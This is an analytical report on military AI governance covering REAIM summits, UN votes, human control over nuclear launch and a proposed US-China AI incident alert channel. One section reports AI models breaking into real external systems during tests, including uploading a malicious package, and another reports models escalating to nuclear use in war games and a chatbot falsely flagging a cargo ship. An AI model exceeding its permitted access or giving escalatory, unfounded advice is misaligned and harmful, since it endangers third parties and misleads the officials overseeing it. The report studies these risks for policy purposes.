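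China and the United States endorsed the first document, only the United States endorsed the second, and neither endorsed the third, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). Of the 85 states at A Coruña, only 35 signed on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs now lists 45 signatories, including three nuclear-armed states: Britain, France and Pakistan.

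RSIS treats the number of endorsements as a measure of how far states will accept limits on military AI, and finds the drop from more than 60 worrying. But several people at the summit told Reuters that tensions between the United States and Europe had made some countries reluctant to sign joint agreements (Waldersee, 2026). The low number may therefore be due as much to those tensions as to doubts about the rules.

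RSIS also notes that the document leaves out three of the five main recommendations of the summits' expert commission, including a permanent forum for dialogue and a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons. In February it was unclear whether there would be another summit, but Kenya has since offered to host one in Nairobi in April 2027.

### The General Assembly takes up military AI

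The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where every country has a vote. In 2024 they sponsored a resolution asking Secretary-General António Guterres to collect states' views on military AI beyond autonomous weapons. In the Assembly's disarmament committee, 165 states voted for it, including the United States, and only North Korea and Russia voted against.

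Guterres published his report on military AI in June 2025. Only 31 states had submitted views, compared with 73 for a similar report on autonomous weapons a year earlier. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) suggests that governments have less developed positions on military AI as a whole than on autonomous weapons. Guterres recommended a dedicated process on military AI, open to all states.

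A second resolution took a small step towards one in December 2025 by calling three days of informal talks in Geneva. It passed by 167 votes to 5, but this time the United States voted against, alongside Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The American delegation said the resolution risked leading to "centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). China voted in favour. The table compares the American and Chinese positions on this resolution and on the voluntary texts.

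| Text | Date | States in favour | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration | February 2023, updated November 2023 | 54 by March 2024 | Endorsed, later suspended its work | Did not endorse |
| *Call to Action* (The Hague) | February 2023 | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| *Blueprint for Action* (Seoul) | September 2024 | More than 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
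| General Assembly resolution 80/58 | December 2025 | 167 | Voted against | Voted for |
| *Pathways to Action* (A Coruña) | February 2026 | 45 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The talks took place from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States. Delegates discussed options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to simple exchanges of information. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that they reached no consensus and that Russia's representative firmly opposed any binding measure. Just Security reports that most states did want a permanent UN process and that many favoured a working group open to every member. China supported a new process, and Russia said it could accept one that worked by consensus and included all the major powers.

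Just Security suggests that requiring consensus might make the United States and Russia more willing to take part, since they could block anything they disliked. But the same requirement has delayed the treaty talks on autonomous weapons for years. Without it, the Assembly could move faster but might produce rules that the strongest armed forces ignore.

The United States still supports some UN work on military AI. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reported that UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, opened a centre on AI, peace and security in June 2026, and that its director said all five major nuclear powers had helped to fund it. The centre is drafting voluntary guidelines for companies that make military AI. Washington may therefore object less to UN research than to UN decisions.

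Two broader initiatives followed in November 2026. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. Signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. Neither the United States nor China signed. Two weeks later, Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*.

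### How a voluntary rule could change behaviour

A government that endorses a voluntary principle can make it binding on its own military by writing it into a defense ministry directive, which soldiers have to follow. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, for example, requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them.

But the Pentagon first issued that directive in 2012 and revised it only weeks before the declaration appeared. Steene and Jenks also trace the declaration's measure on unintended bias to an existing Pentagon principle, and note that NATO has a very similar one. American practice thus shaped the declaration, so the existence of these rules in the United States is not evidence that the declaration changed anything there. The declaration is more likely to have an effect in countries that had no such rules in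 2023. Evidence of an effect would be new directives, training courses or purchasing rules that officials adopted because of the declaration. The number of endorsements and meetings measures support for the declaration, not its effect.

If several armed forces wrote the same testing standards into their contracts, a company would have to meet them to sell to any of those forces, and allies could trust each other's systems more easily in joint operations. Shared standards are harder to establish between rivals. Suppose the United States and China have each built a new autonomous drone that needs another year of testing. Each might be content to wait if it knew the other was waiting too, but if neither can see what the other is doing, each may rush its drone into service for fear of being second. A common standard does not remove that fear unless each side can check that the other follows it,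 and none of these texts provides for inspections.

Reputation is the third possible influence, because a government that breaks a public promise may lose the trust of others. The American record suggests that a great power loses little this way. Within two years the United States went from leading the effort to voting against the General Assembly's resolution and staying away from the talks that followed. According to Just Security, China used the American absence to accuse the United States of weak oversight of its AI companies, but criticism from a rival does little harm. This evidence only concerns American diplomacy, and the Pentagon may still test its systems as carefully as before.

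The war with Iran, in which American forces used the Maven system, was a more direct test of conduct under the declaration. The declaration asks for training against automation bias, but outsiders cannot tell whether the officers who approved the strike on the school in Minab had such training, or enough time to use it. Pearson's *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* treats the use of military AI with little human oversight as a test of whether international rules remain credible.

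### Whether rules for the willing are worth having

Critics can fairly say that voluntary rules bind only states that would have behaved well anyway, since armies already want weapons they can control. If following a rule becomes a disadvantage in wartime, a government can drop it without breaking any law. Voluntary rules may even delay stronger ones, since a state that doesn't want a treaty can point to its endorsement of the voluntary rules as proof that no treaty is necessary.

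The best reply is that states can agree on voluntary rules sooner than on a treaty, and that these rules cover more systems. The declaration gained 54 endorsements in 13 months, while the Geneva talks have gone on since 2014 without reaching formal treaty negotiations. The declaration also covers systems that help people choose targets, which armed forces are already using in war. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) called it a blueprint for a growing consensus.

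Voluntary rules can also prepare the way for law. The Geneva expert group's draft of December 2025 has much in common with the declaration, including measures on testing, training and deactivation. The overlap doesn't prove that the drafters borrowed from the declaration, since many of the same governments worked on both texts. The influence of the REAIM summits is clearer, because their sponsors later brought the subject before the General Assembly.

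The Cold War offers a more encouraging precedent, in which modest promises led to much stronger ones. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which was not a treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other states agreed to give three weeks' notice of military exercises involving more than 25,000 troops. In Stockholm in 1986, they lowered the threshold to 13,000, doubled the notice period and accepted inspections that the host could not refuse. But both sides in the Cold War took part from the beginning, whereas the only REAIM document that both the United States and China have endorsed is the vaguest of the three.

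Even if every state followed these rules, they would mainly reduce inadvertent escalation, as a treaty on autonomous weapons would, and do little about preventive war. The confidence-building measures in *Pathways to Action* could help more between rivals than the principles on testing, because they address misunderstanding directly. The United States and China could also exchange policies or set up a crisis line without holding a summit or endorsing the document.

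## Human control over nuclear launch and decisions to use force

The United States and China have accepted one rule for military AI at the highest level: a person must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed it in November 2024, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now endorsed some version of it. In November 2026, according to the US Treasury secretary, Donald Trump and Xi agreed on a much broader rule for military decisions in general, but China's official account of their talks does not mention it. Both rules are meant to prevent inadvertent escalation. They cover who makes the final decision but do not limit how much of the information behind it comes from machines.

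### What the nuclear powers have promised

Britain promised in June 2022 to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control regardless of how it used AI. Two months later it joined the United States and France in a broader promise to keep people involved in, and in control of, every action critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* traces how other governments followed. The Trump administration repeated the American pledge in May 2026, including the phrase "informing and executing". Russia told the other members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2026 that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces. India and Pakistan have also endorsed the principle of human control.

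China made a later and narrower commitment. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that in September 2024 China declined to sign the *Blueprint for Action*, which used the Western wording, at the military AI summit in Seoul. When Xi met Biden in Lima on 16 November, the two affirmed only the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement that Renshaw and Hunnicutt quote in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. That wording does not cover informing a leader's decision or carrying out the order.

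Even this single sentence took a year of "grinding diplomacy", according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026). Yet neither country gave up anything it had planned to do. The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said nobody had feared that nuclear weapons were about to be handed over to AI, and called the principle a good place to start.

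### The General Assembly vote

A year later the UN General Assembly tried to turn these separate promises into a common standard. Its resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of the whole of nuclear command, control and communications, the network through which a government detects an attack and gives orders to its nuclear forces. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines ruling out systems that start a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own, and to voluntarily tell other states how they put those doctrines into practice. The resolution is not legally binding.

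The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour, and six voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

| State | Public position on human control | Vote on resolution 80/23 |
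|---|---|---|
| United States | Covers informing and executing the president's decisions | Against |
| Britain | Covers informing and executing decisions | Against |
| France | Covers informing and executing decisions | Against |
| Russia | Human judgement plays a decisive role | Against |
| China | Covers the decision to use nuclear weapons | Abstained |
| India | Decisions remain under human control | Abstained |
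| Pakistan | Supports the principle and urges others to endorse it | Abstained |
| Israel | None listed by the Arms Control Association | Against |
| North Korea | None listed by the Arms Control Association | Against |

RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* summarises the reasons they gave. The three Western powers objected that the text left out the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly took it up, and China gave similar reasons. Pakistan complained that the text left out risks outside command systems and differences in how states manage their forces.

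The Western powers seem to have objected less to what the rule required than to who would set it. Their own pledge already covers informing and executing decisions, which is most of what a command network does. RSIS suggests that the nuclear powers wanted to keep even a non-binding resolution from creating expectations about their conduct. The American vote also fits a general opposition to UN rules on military AI. The subject is on the agenda of the Assembly's 2026 session, so the nuclear powers cannot avoid it altogether.

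### The Trump–Xi understanding of November 2026

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, two months after agreeing to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The day after the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on CNBC that they had also agreed on a rule for military AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes his remarks, which amount to more than one rule.

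Bessent first said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" made with "SI", or super intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. He then said that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. The first version would require a person to take part when a destroyer's defences fire on an approaching drone. The later versions probably would not, because the shot would be too small to count as major, although it could start a war. Requiring involvement is also weaker than requiring control, since an officer who watches a screen while software picks the targets is involved in the attack but does not control it.

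China's official account is more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's advice and does not mention military decisions or an agreement about them. The idea was not new in Shenzhen. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) had already linked the phrase to Xi's talks with Trump in September. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Euronews contrasted the two leaders' wider positions on AI in its headline, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

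Neither side has explained how the military agreement would work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The evidence for the agreement is an account of a conversation by one American official, Bessent. His account may well be accurate, but China's own report of the meeting neither confirms nor contradicts it, and the only Chinese statement of what was promised is Xi's sentence about human control. The 2024 statement is narrower but much firmer, because both countries agreed on its wording and the General Assembly has recorded it as their position.

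### What human control leaves open

Military planners call a person "in the loop" if a weapon cannot attack until that person selects and authorises the target. A person "on the loop" can stop an attack but does not have to approve it. These definitions suit a single weapon better than a nuclear command system, in which many people and machines contribute to one decision. According to SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025), states have not agreed on what "human control" or "human in the loop" means in nuclear command. The Arms Control Association finds no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put human control into practice.

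A decision to retaliate against a nuclear attack would pass through roughly five steps:

1. Satellites and radars pick up signs of a launch, and the warning system judges whether they are missiles.
2. Intelligence staff compare the warning with what they know about the rival's forces and intentions.
3. Military staff draw up options and estimate what each would lead to.
4. The leader chooses one, or decides to wait.
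5. Officers confirm that the order is genuine and carry it out.

The Biden–Xi statement applies only to the fourth step, so a government could automate the first three and still comply. Its president might have six minutes to read an AI-written summary giving a 97% chance of attack and to pick one of three AI-drafted responses. The Western pledge also requires human involvement in actions critical to informing the decision, but an officer who glances at the summary and passes it on might satisfy that requirement.

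Even a very accurate warning system can mislead the person who makes the final decision. Suppose a system checks for an attack every day, never misses a real one, and raises a false alarm on one day in 100,000, or about once in 270 years. If a real attack comes on one day in a million, then a million days would bring one true alarm and about ten false ones. The system would be 99.999% accurate, but about ten out of every eleven alarms would be false.

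In a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack on a given day might be one in a thousand, the same million days would bring 1,000 true alarms and still only about ten false ones, so an alarm would be right 99% of the time. How far to believe an alarm therefore depends on a political judgement about the rival, which the sensors can't supply. The calculation assumes that the rate of false alarms is known and stays the same in a crisis, when forces on both sides behave unusually. RSIS notes that little data exists for training or testing AI in nuclear command, so a system that does well in simulations may fail in use. An enemy might also have tampered with the training data.

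A person can catch a warning system's error, as happened in the best-known false alarm. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack was unlikely to begin with so few and reported a malfunction. The system had in fact registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches.

### Automation bias and time pressure

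A later officer might lack Petrov's distrust of the equipment and accept a wrong answer. Such automation bias is among the main concerns of Toni Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a set of recommendations from a research project she led at the Australian National University from 2022 to 2025. The project's report also warns that people who rely on such systems may stop using their own expertise and gradually lose it, which would leave them less able to catch errors.

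The bias has already led to deaths in conventional war. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries misidentified a British jet and an American one as enemy missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. People were supervising the batteries but had only moments to question the system's output.

Time pressure makes the bias worse. A missile fired from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine may take less than half as long. Faster analysis could give a leader more time to think. It could also lead the armed forces to expect a faster answer, particularly if they believe that AI has sped up the rival's decisions. RSIS warns that AI advice can look more objective than human advice, making it harder for a hurried operator to resist.

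AI might also correct human mistakes. In Erskine's collection, Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes argue that it could help leaders recognise when a rival is acting out of fear, and see what they have done to cause that fear. They base this on thought experiments about the Cuban missile crisis and Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that alarmed Soviet leaders. Sarah Logan warns in the same collection that language models learn mostly from English-language text on the internet. Such text is a poor basis for judging what leaders in Beijing or Pyongyang fear.

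### Language models in simulated crises

If officials take advice from AI in a crisis, it matters what the AI tends to recommend. Researchers have tested this by having language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the part of governments. In an early experiment from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models. In each run, one model controlled eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days and chose their actions from a list that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate, often in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

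Newer models have not proved more peaceful in such games. Early in 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play rival nuclear-armed leaders in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, intended for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare, but no model surrendered or gave in to its opponent's demands, even when losing. OpenAI's model was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. This is worrying because the technology is meant to help people under time pressure.

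These games are complicated, so it is hard to tell what made a model escalate. *The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) used a simpler design. It gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, five war scenarios and asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how definitely it would order an intervention. Seven facts varied in each scenario, and each had two settings, such as a high or low chance of victory. Running each of the 128 resulting versions of each scenario 100 times produced 64,000 answers.

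The average score was 35, and about a fifth of the answers were above 50. Strong public support for the war raised the score by 26 points, and a high chance of victory raised it by 23. Heavy casualties, economic damage and international condemnation each lowered it by much less, and civilian deaths had the smallest effect. If the two largest effects add up, the model's average score would be about 59 with both public support and a high chance of victory, and about 11 with neither.

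One of the seven facts was whether the opportunity to attack was about to close. Fear of losing that opportunity motivates preventive war. This fact had little effect on GPT-4o mini's recommendations in most scenarios, but it had more effect on those of two more capable models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All these models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about whether today's most advanced models would recommend attacking a rising rival early.

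Chupilkin also found that average scores ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini differed by more than 30 points, although they came from the same company. A defence ministry that changed its supplier, or switched to a cheaper model from the same company, might therefore get very different advice on the same facts without knowing why.

Simulations are good at exposing such differences, and a government could run them on any model before using it in a crisis. But they are a poor guide to what governments would do. No leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, despite many crises, while Payne's models used them in nearly every game. A model has no country to lose and no generals or ministers to talk it out of an attack, and it can make only the moves the researcher allows. It may also treat the exercise as a story that is supposed to end in an attack.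 The experiments also put models in charge, which the nuclear powers have promised not to do.

The danger lies more in how people respond to a model's advice. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer in Erskine's project, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges and found that they generally trust AI, depending partly on whether humans oversee the system. That seems sensible, but the advice could go unchecked if each officer relies on it because someone else is supposed to be checking.

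### Recommendations for decisions to use force

Erskine's project covers any decision to start a war, nuclear or not. It deals both with systems that would respond to an attack automatically and with those that only advise. Its members wrote separate briefs, and several would fill gaps that the leaders' statements leave:

- Jenny Davis would prohibit automating the decision to use force, and would have senior officers and intelligence specialists, not technicians, interpret what the AI produces.
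- Benjamin Zala would restrict what AI-assisted warning data may be used for. It could help forces to evade an attack, for instance, without serving as grounds for launching one. He would also examine the warning systems of non-nuclear allies.
- Ashley Deeks would not replace people with machines unless the machines are more accurate, partly because an adversary may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's.
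- Neil Renic would deliberately leave some slack in the process, and would use virtual reality to find the speed at which people can no longer reason or intervene.
- Erskine herself would teach leaders that an AI recommendation is a guess based on data, and design systems that keep reminding users of their limits.

Erskine worries that an AI system could make a war look more permissible than it is by giving a single confident answer to a question on which lawyers and ministers ought to disagree. Leaders might also feel less responsible for a war that the system had recommended.

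Most of these proposals rest on argument, and few have been tested in a command centre. On-screen warnings, for example, are easy to ignore once people have seen them many times. Renic's proposal for slack most directly addresses the danger of inadvertent escalation, because it would protect the minutes someone like Petrov needs to doubt an alarm. Armed forces are also likely to resist it most, since they buy AI largely to save time. Unlike the others, Zala's limit on warning data can make a government that adopts it safer even if its rival does not follow.

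### Whether states would keep the pledge

Outsiders cannot check whether a nuclear power keeps a promise to leave launch decisions to humans, because the evidence would lie in launch procedures and software, which are among a state's most closely guarded secrets. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) accepts that agreements to restrict AI are hard to verify and recommends that states manage the risk through self-imposed limits.

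Such limits can work if each state has its own reason to keep them. A leader who lets a machine launch nuclear weapons risks national destruction through a software error or a hacker's trick. He also gives up his most important power, which few presidents and even fewer dictators would do willingly. A state has little to gain by cheating, because secretly automating its launch decision would mostly endanger the state itself, whereas secretly building extra missiles would give it an advantage over its rival. The pledge therefore depends less on trust than most arms control does.

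The Soviet "dead hand" shows where this reasoning can fail. Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation, so in the 1980s they introduced a system called Perimeter, which they could switch on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the high command, it would allow a retaliatory launch without further orders from the top. Partly because of this precedent, Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would respect a ban.

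The Soviet Perimeter system, nicknamed "Dead Hand," is a less clear precedent for automated launch than its nickname suggests. According to most accounts by former Soviet officials, a few officers in a deep bunker controlled the last step, and the leadership had considered and rejected a fully automatic version. Such a system can calm a crisis, because leaders who know that retaliation is certain have less reason to launch on an unconfirmed warning. But Moscow kept Perimeter secret, and the West learned of it only after the Cold War. If a state could hide such a system for years, a rival today has no good reason to trust an unverified promise about software.

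States have the strongest motive to automate nuclear launch when they doubt that their forces or leaders would survive a first strike. North Korea, which is not on the Arms Control Association's list of states that have pledged to keep human control over nuclear launch, adopted a law in 2022 under which it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. The law does not make clear whether a machine or an officer with advance orders would launch the strike. If advances in AI made another state's retaliatory forces easier to find, that state would have a similar motive to automate, so the pledge depends partly on keeping those forces secure.

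The United States and China could invite other countries to join their statement, as an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) proposed, or extend it to cover the steps before a decision to use nuclear weapons. Extending it would do more to prevent a war between them. Each could promise, for instance, never to treat a warning as confirmed until people had checked it against a second, independent kind of sensor. The United States already compares satellite and radar data, so it could keep this promise with little change. China has so far avoided any wording that covers more than the decision itself, and its promise would mean little to the United States unless it revealed something about how its warning system works.

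## The US-China dialogue and alert channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The channel could be most useful when an AI system causes harm that its owners did not intend and the other government is about to treat it as an attack. As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents it would cover or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

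### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The US and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the meeting as "setting up the table" and says it produced no concrete result. Official talks then lapsed for two years.

In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to revive government talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Treasury Secretary Bessent said the United States could hold talks because it was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). Contacts over the summer were informal. Domino Theory mentions one between Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and China's science minister, on the sidelines of a G20 meeting in North Carolina.

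The idea of an alert system became public on 20 September, when Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent presented this as a communication channel, well short of a treaty, and that China did not say whether it accepted. Both governments announced a deal within a week.

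Two days before the New York meeting, CNN reported a near miss, which Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the talks, retells. During the conflict with Iran, an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment. The two governments had already planned to discuss AI that month, and neither has linked the incident to their agreement, though Huxiu suggests that the incident produced it.

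In a speech in New York in November, Bessent said the dialogue would let the two sides compare how they test advanced models before release. He did not offer to slow AI development (ChinaTechNews, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they also reached an understanding that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

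Public reports do not make clear whether officials held the dialogue itself in November. Caixin's commentary on what the two sides should discuss next, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the meeting as due that month when it was published on 24 November. If the dialogue did take place, it is not publicly known to have produced an agreed procedure for alerts.

### What the two governments announced

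Washington and Beijing published separate texts in September, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

| Point | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
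| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

The American and Chinese texts agree on everything of substance, which makes this a firmer commitment than the later understanding on military decisions. They differ mainly in the name. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese text does not use the term. This could matter if American officials began to reserve "SI" for the most advanced models, because the channel might then cover the chatbot that misjudged the cargo ship only on the Chinese reading.

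Neither text defines an incident or requires anyone to report one. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the form of the notifications is also unclear.

### The break-ins of 2026

Several American companies have had to report incidents that such a channel might cover. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real external systems during cybersecurity tests. The company explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks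 recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide their actions.

Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins, covered in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics system. EconoTimes reports that this happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and that OpenAI found no evidence that individual patients' records were accessed.

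Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack. Suppose instead that an American company's model mistook its environment for a simulation and broke into a Shanghai software firm that supplied the Chinese navy, stealing passwords and leaving malicious code behind. Chinese investigators would see a fast, skilful intrusion into a military supplier from American IP addresses, which is also what an American intelligence operation would look like. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has warned that governments could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation.

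The two governments would need to find out different things:

| Question | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Which company ran the model, and how it reached the internet | Whether the intruder was a company's model or a spy agency |
| Extent | Which systems the model entered, and what it copied or left behind | Whether the code has spread from the supplier to the navy |
| Control | Whether the company has stopped every copy of the model | Whether the intrusion is over or is the start of something larger |
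| Aftermath | Whether China will accept the explanation | Whether anyone in the United States still holds the stolen data |

The US government would start with almost none of this information, because the company would have it. The Chinese government would know what had happened to the Shanghai firm but could only guess why.

### How an alert would work

An alert has five parts: a trigger, a sender, proof that it is genuine, a message and a response. The two governments have not publicly settled any of them. Bessent has said only that either side should be able to warn the other promptly and directly about a serious incident, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

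It is difficult to decide which incidents should trigger an alert because there are so many. Huxiu cites a British organisation that counted 306 cases of AI systems escaping control in July 2026, about ten a day. If the channel carried them all, its readers would soon stop paying attention. The American threshold of a "national security event" would cut the number sharply, but a company may not know in the first hours whether a break-in is that serious. Huxiu reports that the two sides also disagree about who decides what is serious, and that China wants reciprocity so that the United States cannot set the definition alone. One solution would be to base the trigger on facts that a company can establish quickly, such as whether its model has entered a computer in the other country without permission.

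A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union offers a model for what should trigger an alert. Each side promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident with a nuclear weapon that could create a risk of nuclear war, and to do the same if its warning systems detected unidentified objects. A government therefore had to report alarming events even if it had not caused them. A similar rule for AI would let China ask about the intrusion in Shanghai before Washington had heard of it. It might also have helped with the cargo ship. American officials did not know that their AI had made a mistake, so they would have had no reason to report one, but they could have asked China what the ship was carrying.

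On the sending side, the company would have to tell its own government within hours, and an official would then need authority to tell the other country. The Treasury has led the talks for the United States, although it neither tests AI models nor commands the forces that might respond to a cyberattack. China had not clearly named anyone to run its side when Huxiu published its commentary in late September. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders can create a channel simply by endorsing it, but a working process needs agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise the next step. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a coordinating group supported by subgroups of technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists, with separate military and civilian sides.

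Since the 1960s, governments have used encrypted links and regular test messages to confirm that a message really comes from the other government. Proving that the message is true is much harder. If Washington gave the exact times of the intrusion and the accounts the model had used, the Shanghai firm could compare them with its own records. A match would prove that the Americans knew about the intrusion, but not that the intrusion was an accident.

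An alert would be more convincing evidence if it explained how to remove the intruder and arrived before China had noticed anything. A spy agency would be reluctant to send such a message, because it would lose its access. But to show how the model got in, Washington might have to reveal a software flaw that American companies had not yet fixed, or one that its own spies were using. It would also reveal something about how capable the model was. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, thinks cooperation could begin with limited exchanges of technical information that give away nothing sensitive. An alert might qualify if it named the affected machines and the time of the attack but left out how the company had built the model.

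How much China should believe an alert depends on how often Washington would lie. Suppose that of 100 intrusions like this one, 80 are espionage and 20 are accidents. Washington reports 15 of the accidents within a day, but also passes off four of the espionage cases as accidents. China then receives 19 alerts, 15 of them true, so an alert raises the chance that an intrusion was an accident from 20% to 79%. If Washington instead passed off 40 of the espionage cases as accidents, 15 of 55 alerts would be true, and an alert would raise the chance to only 27%.

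A channel also makes unreported intrusions more suspicious. In the first case, China would receive no alert about 81 of the intrusions, 76 of them espionage, so the chance that an unreported intrusion was deliberate would rise from 80% to 94%. If an American company had failed to notice what its model was doing, the channel would make its government look guiltier. The two sides could reduce this danger by agreeing not to treat a missing alert as proof that an intrusion was deliberate, and by letting the victim ask first.

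On receiving an alert, China would ideally acknowledge it, disconnect the affected machines and hold off on retaliating while investigators checked the details. The two sides would also need to agree when the next message was due, because the first would probably contain mistakes. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as summarised by EconoTimes, that the countries have no common understanding of how to respond to a warning. Godek and Elmgren would also have the two countries jointly review each incident, which could gradually show whether past alerts had been honest.

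### What earlier hotlines achieved

The best-known precedent is the direct link that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, some messages between their leaders had taken most of a day to send, decode and translate. The link used teleprinters because written messages gave each side time to think and reduced the risk of mistranslation.

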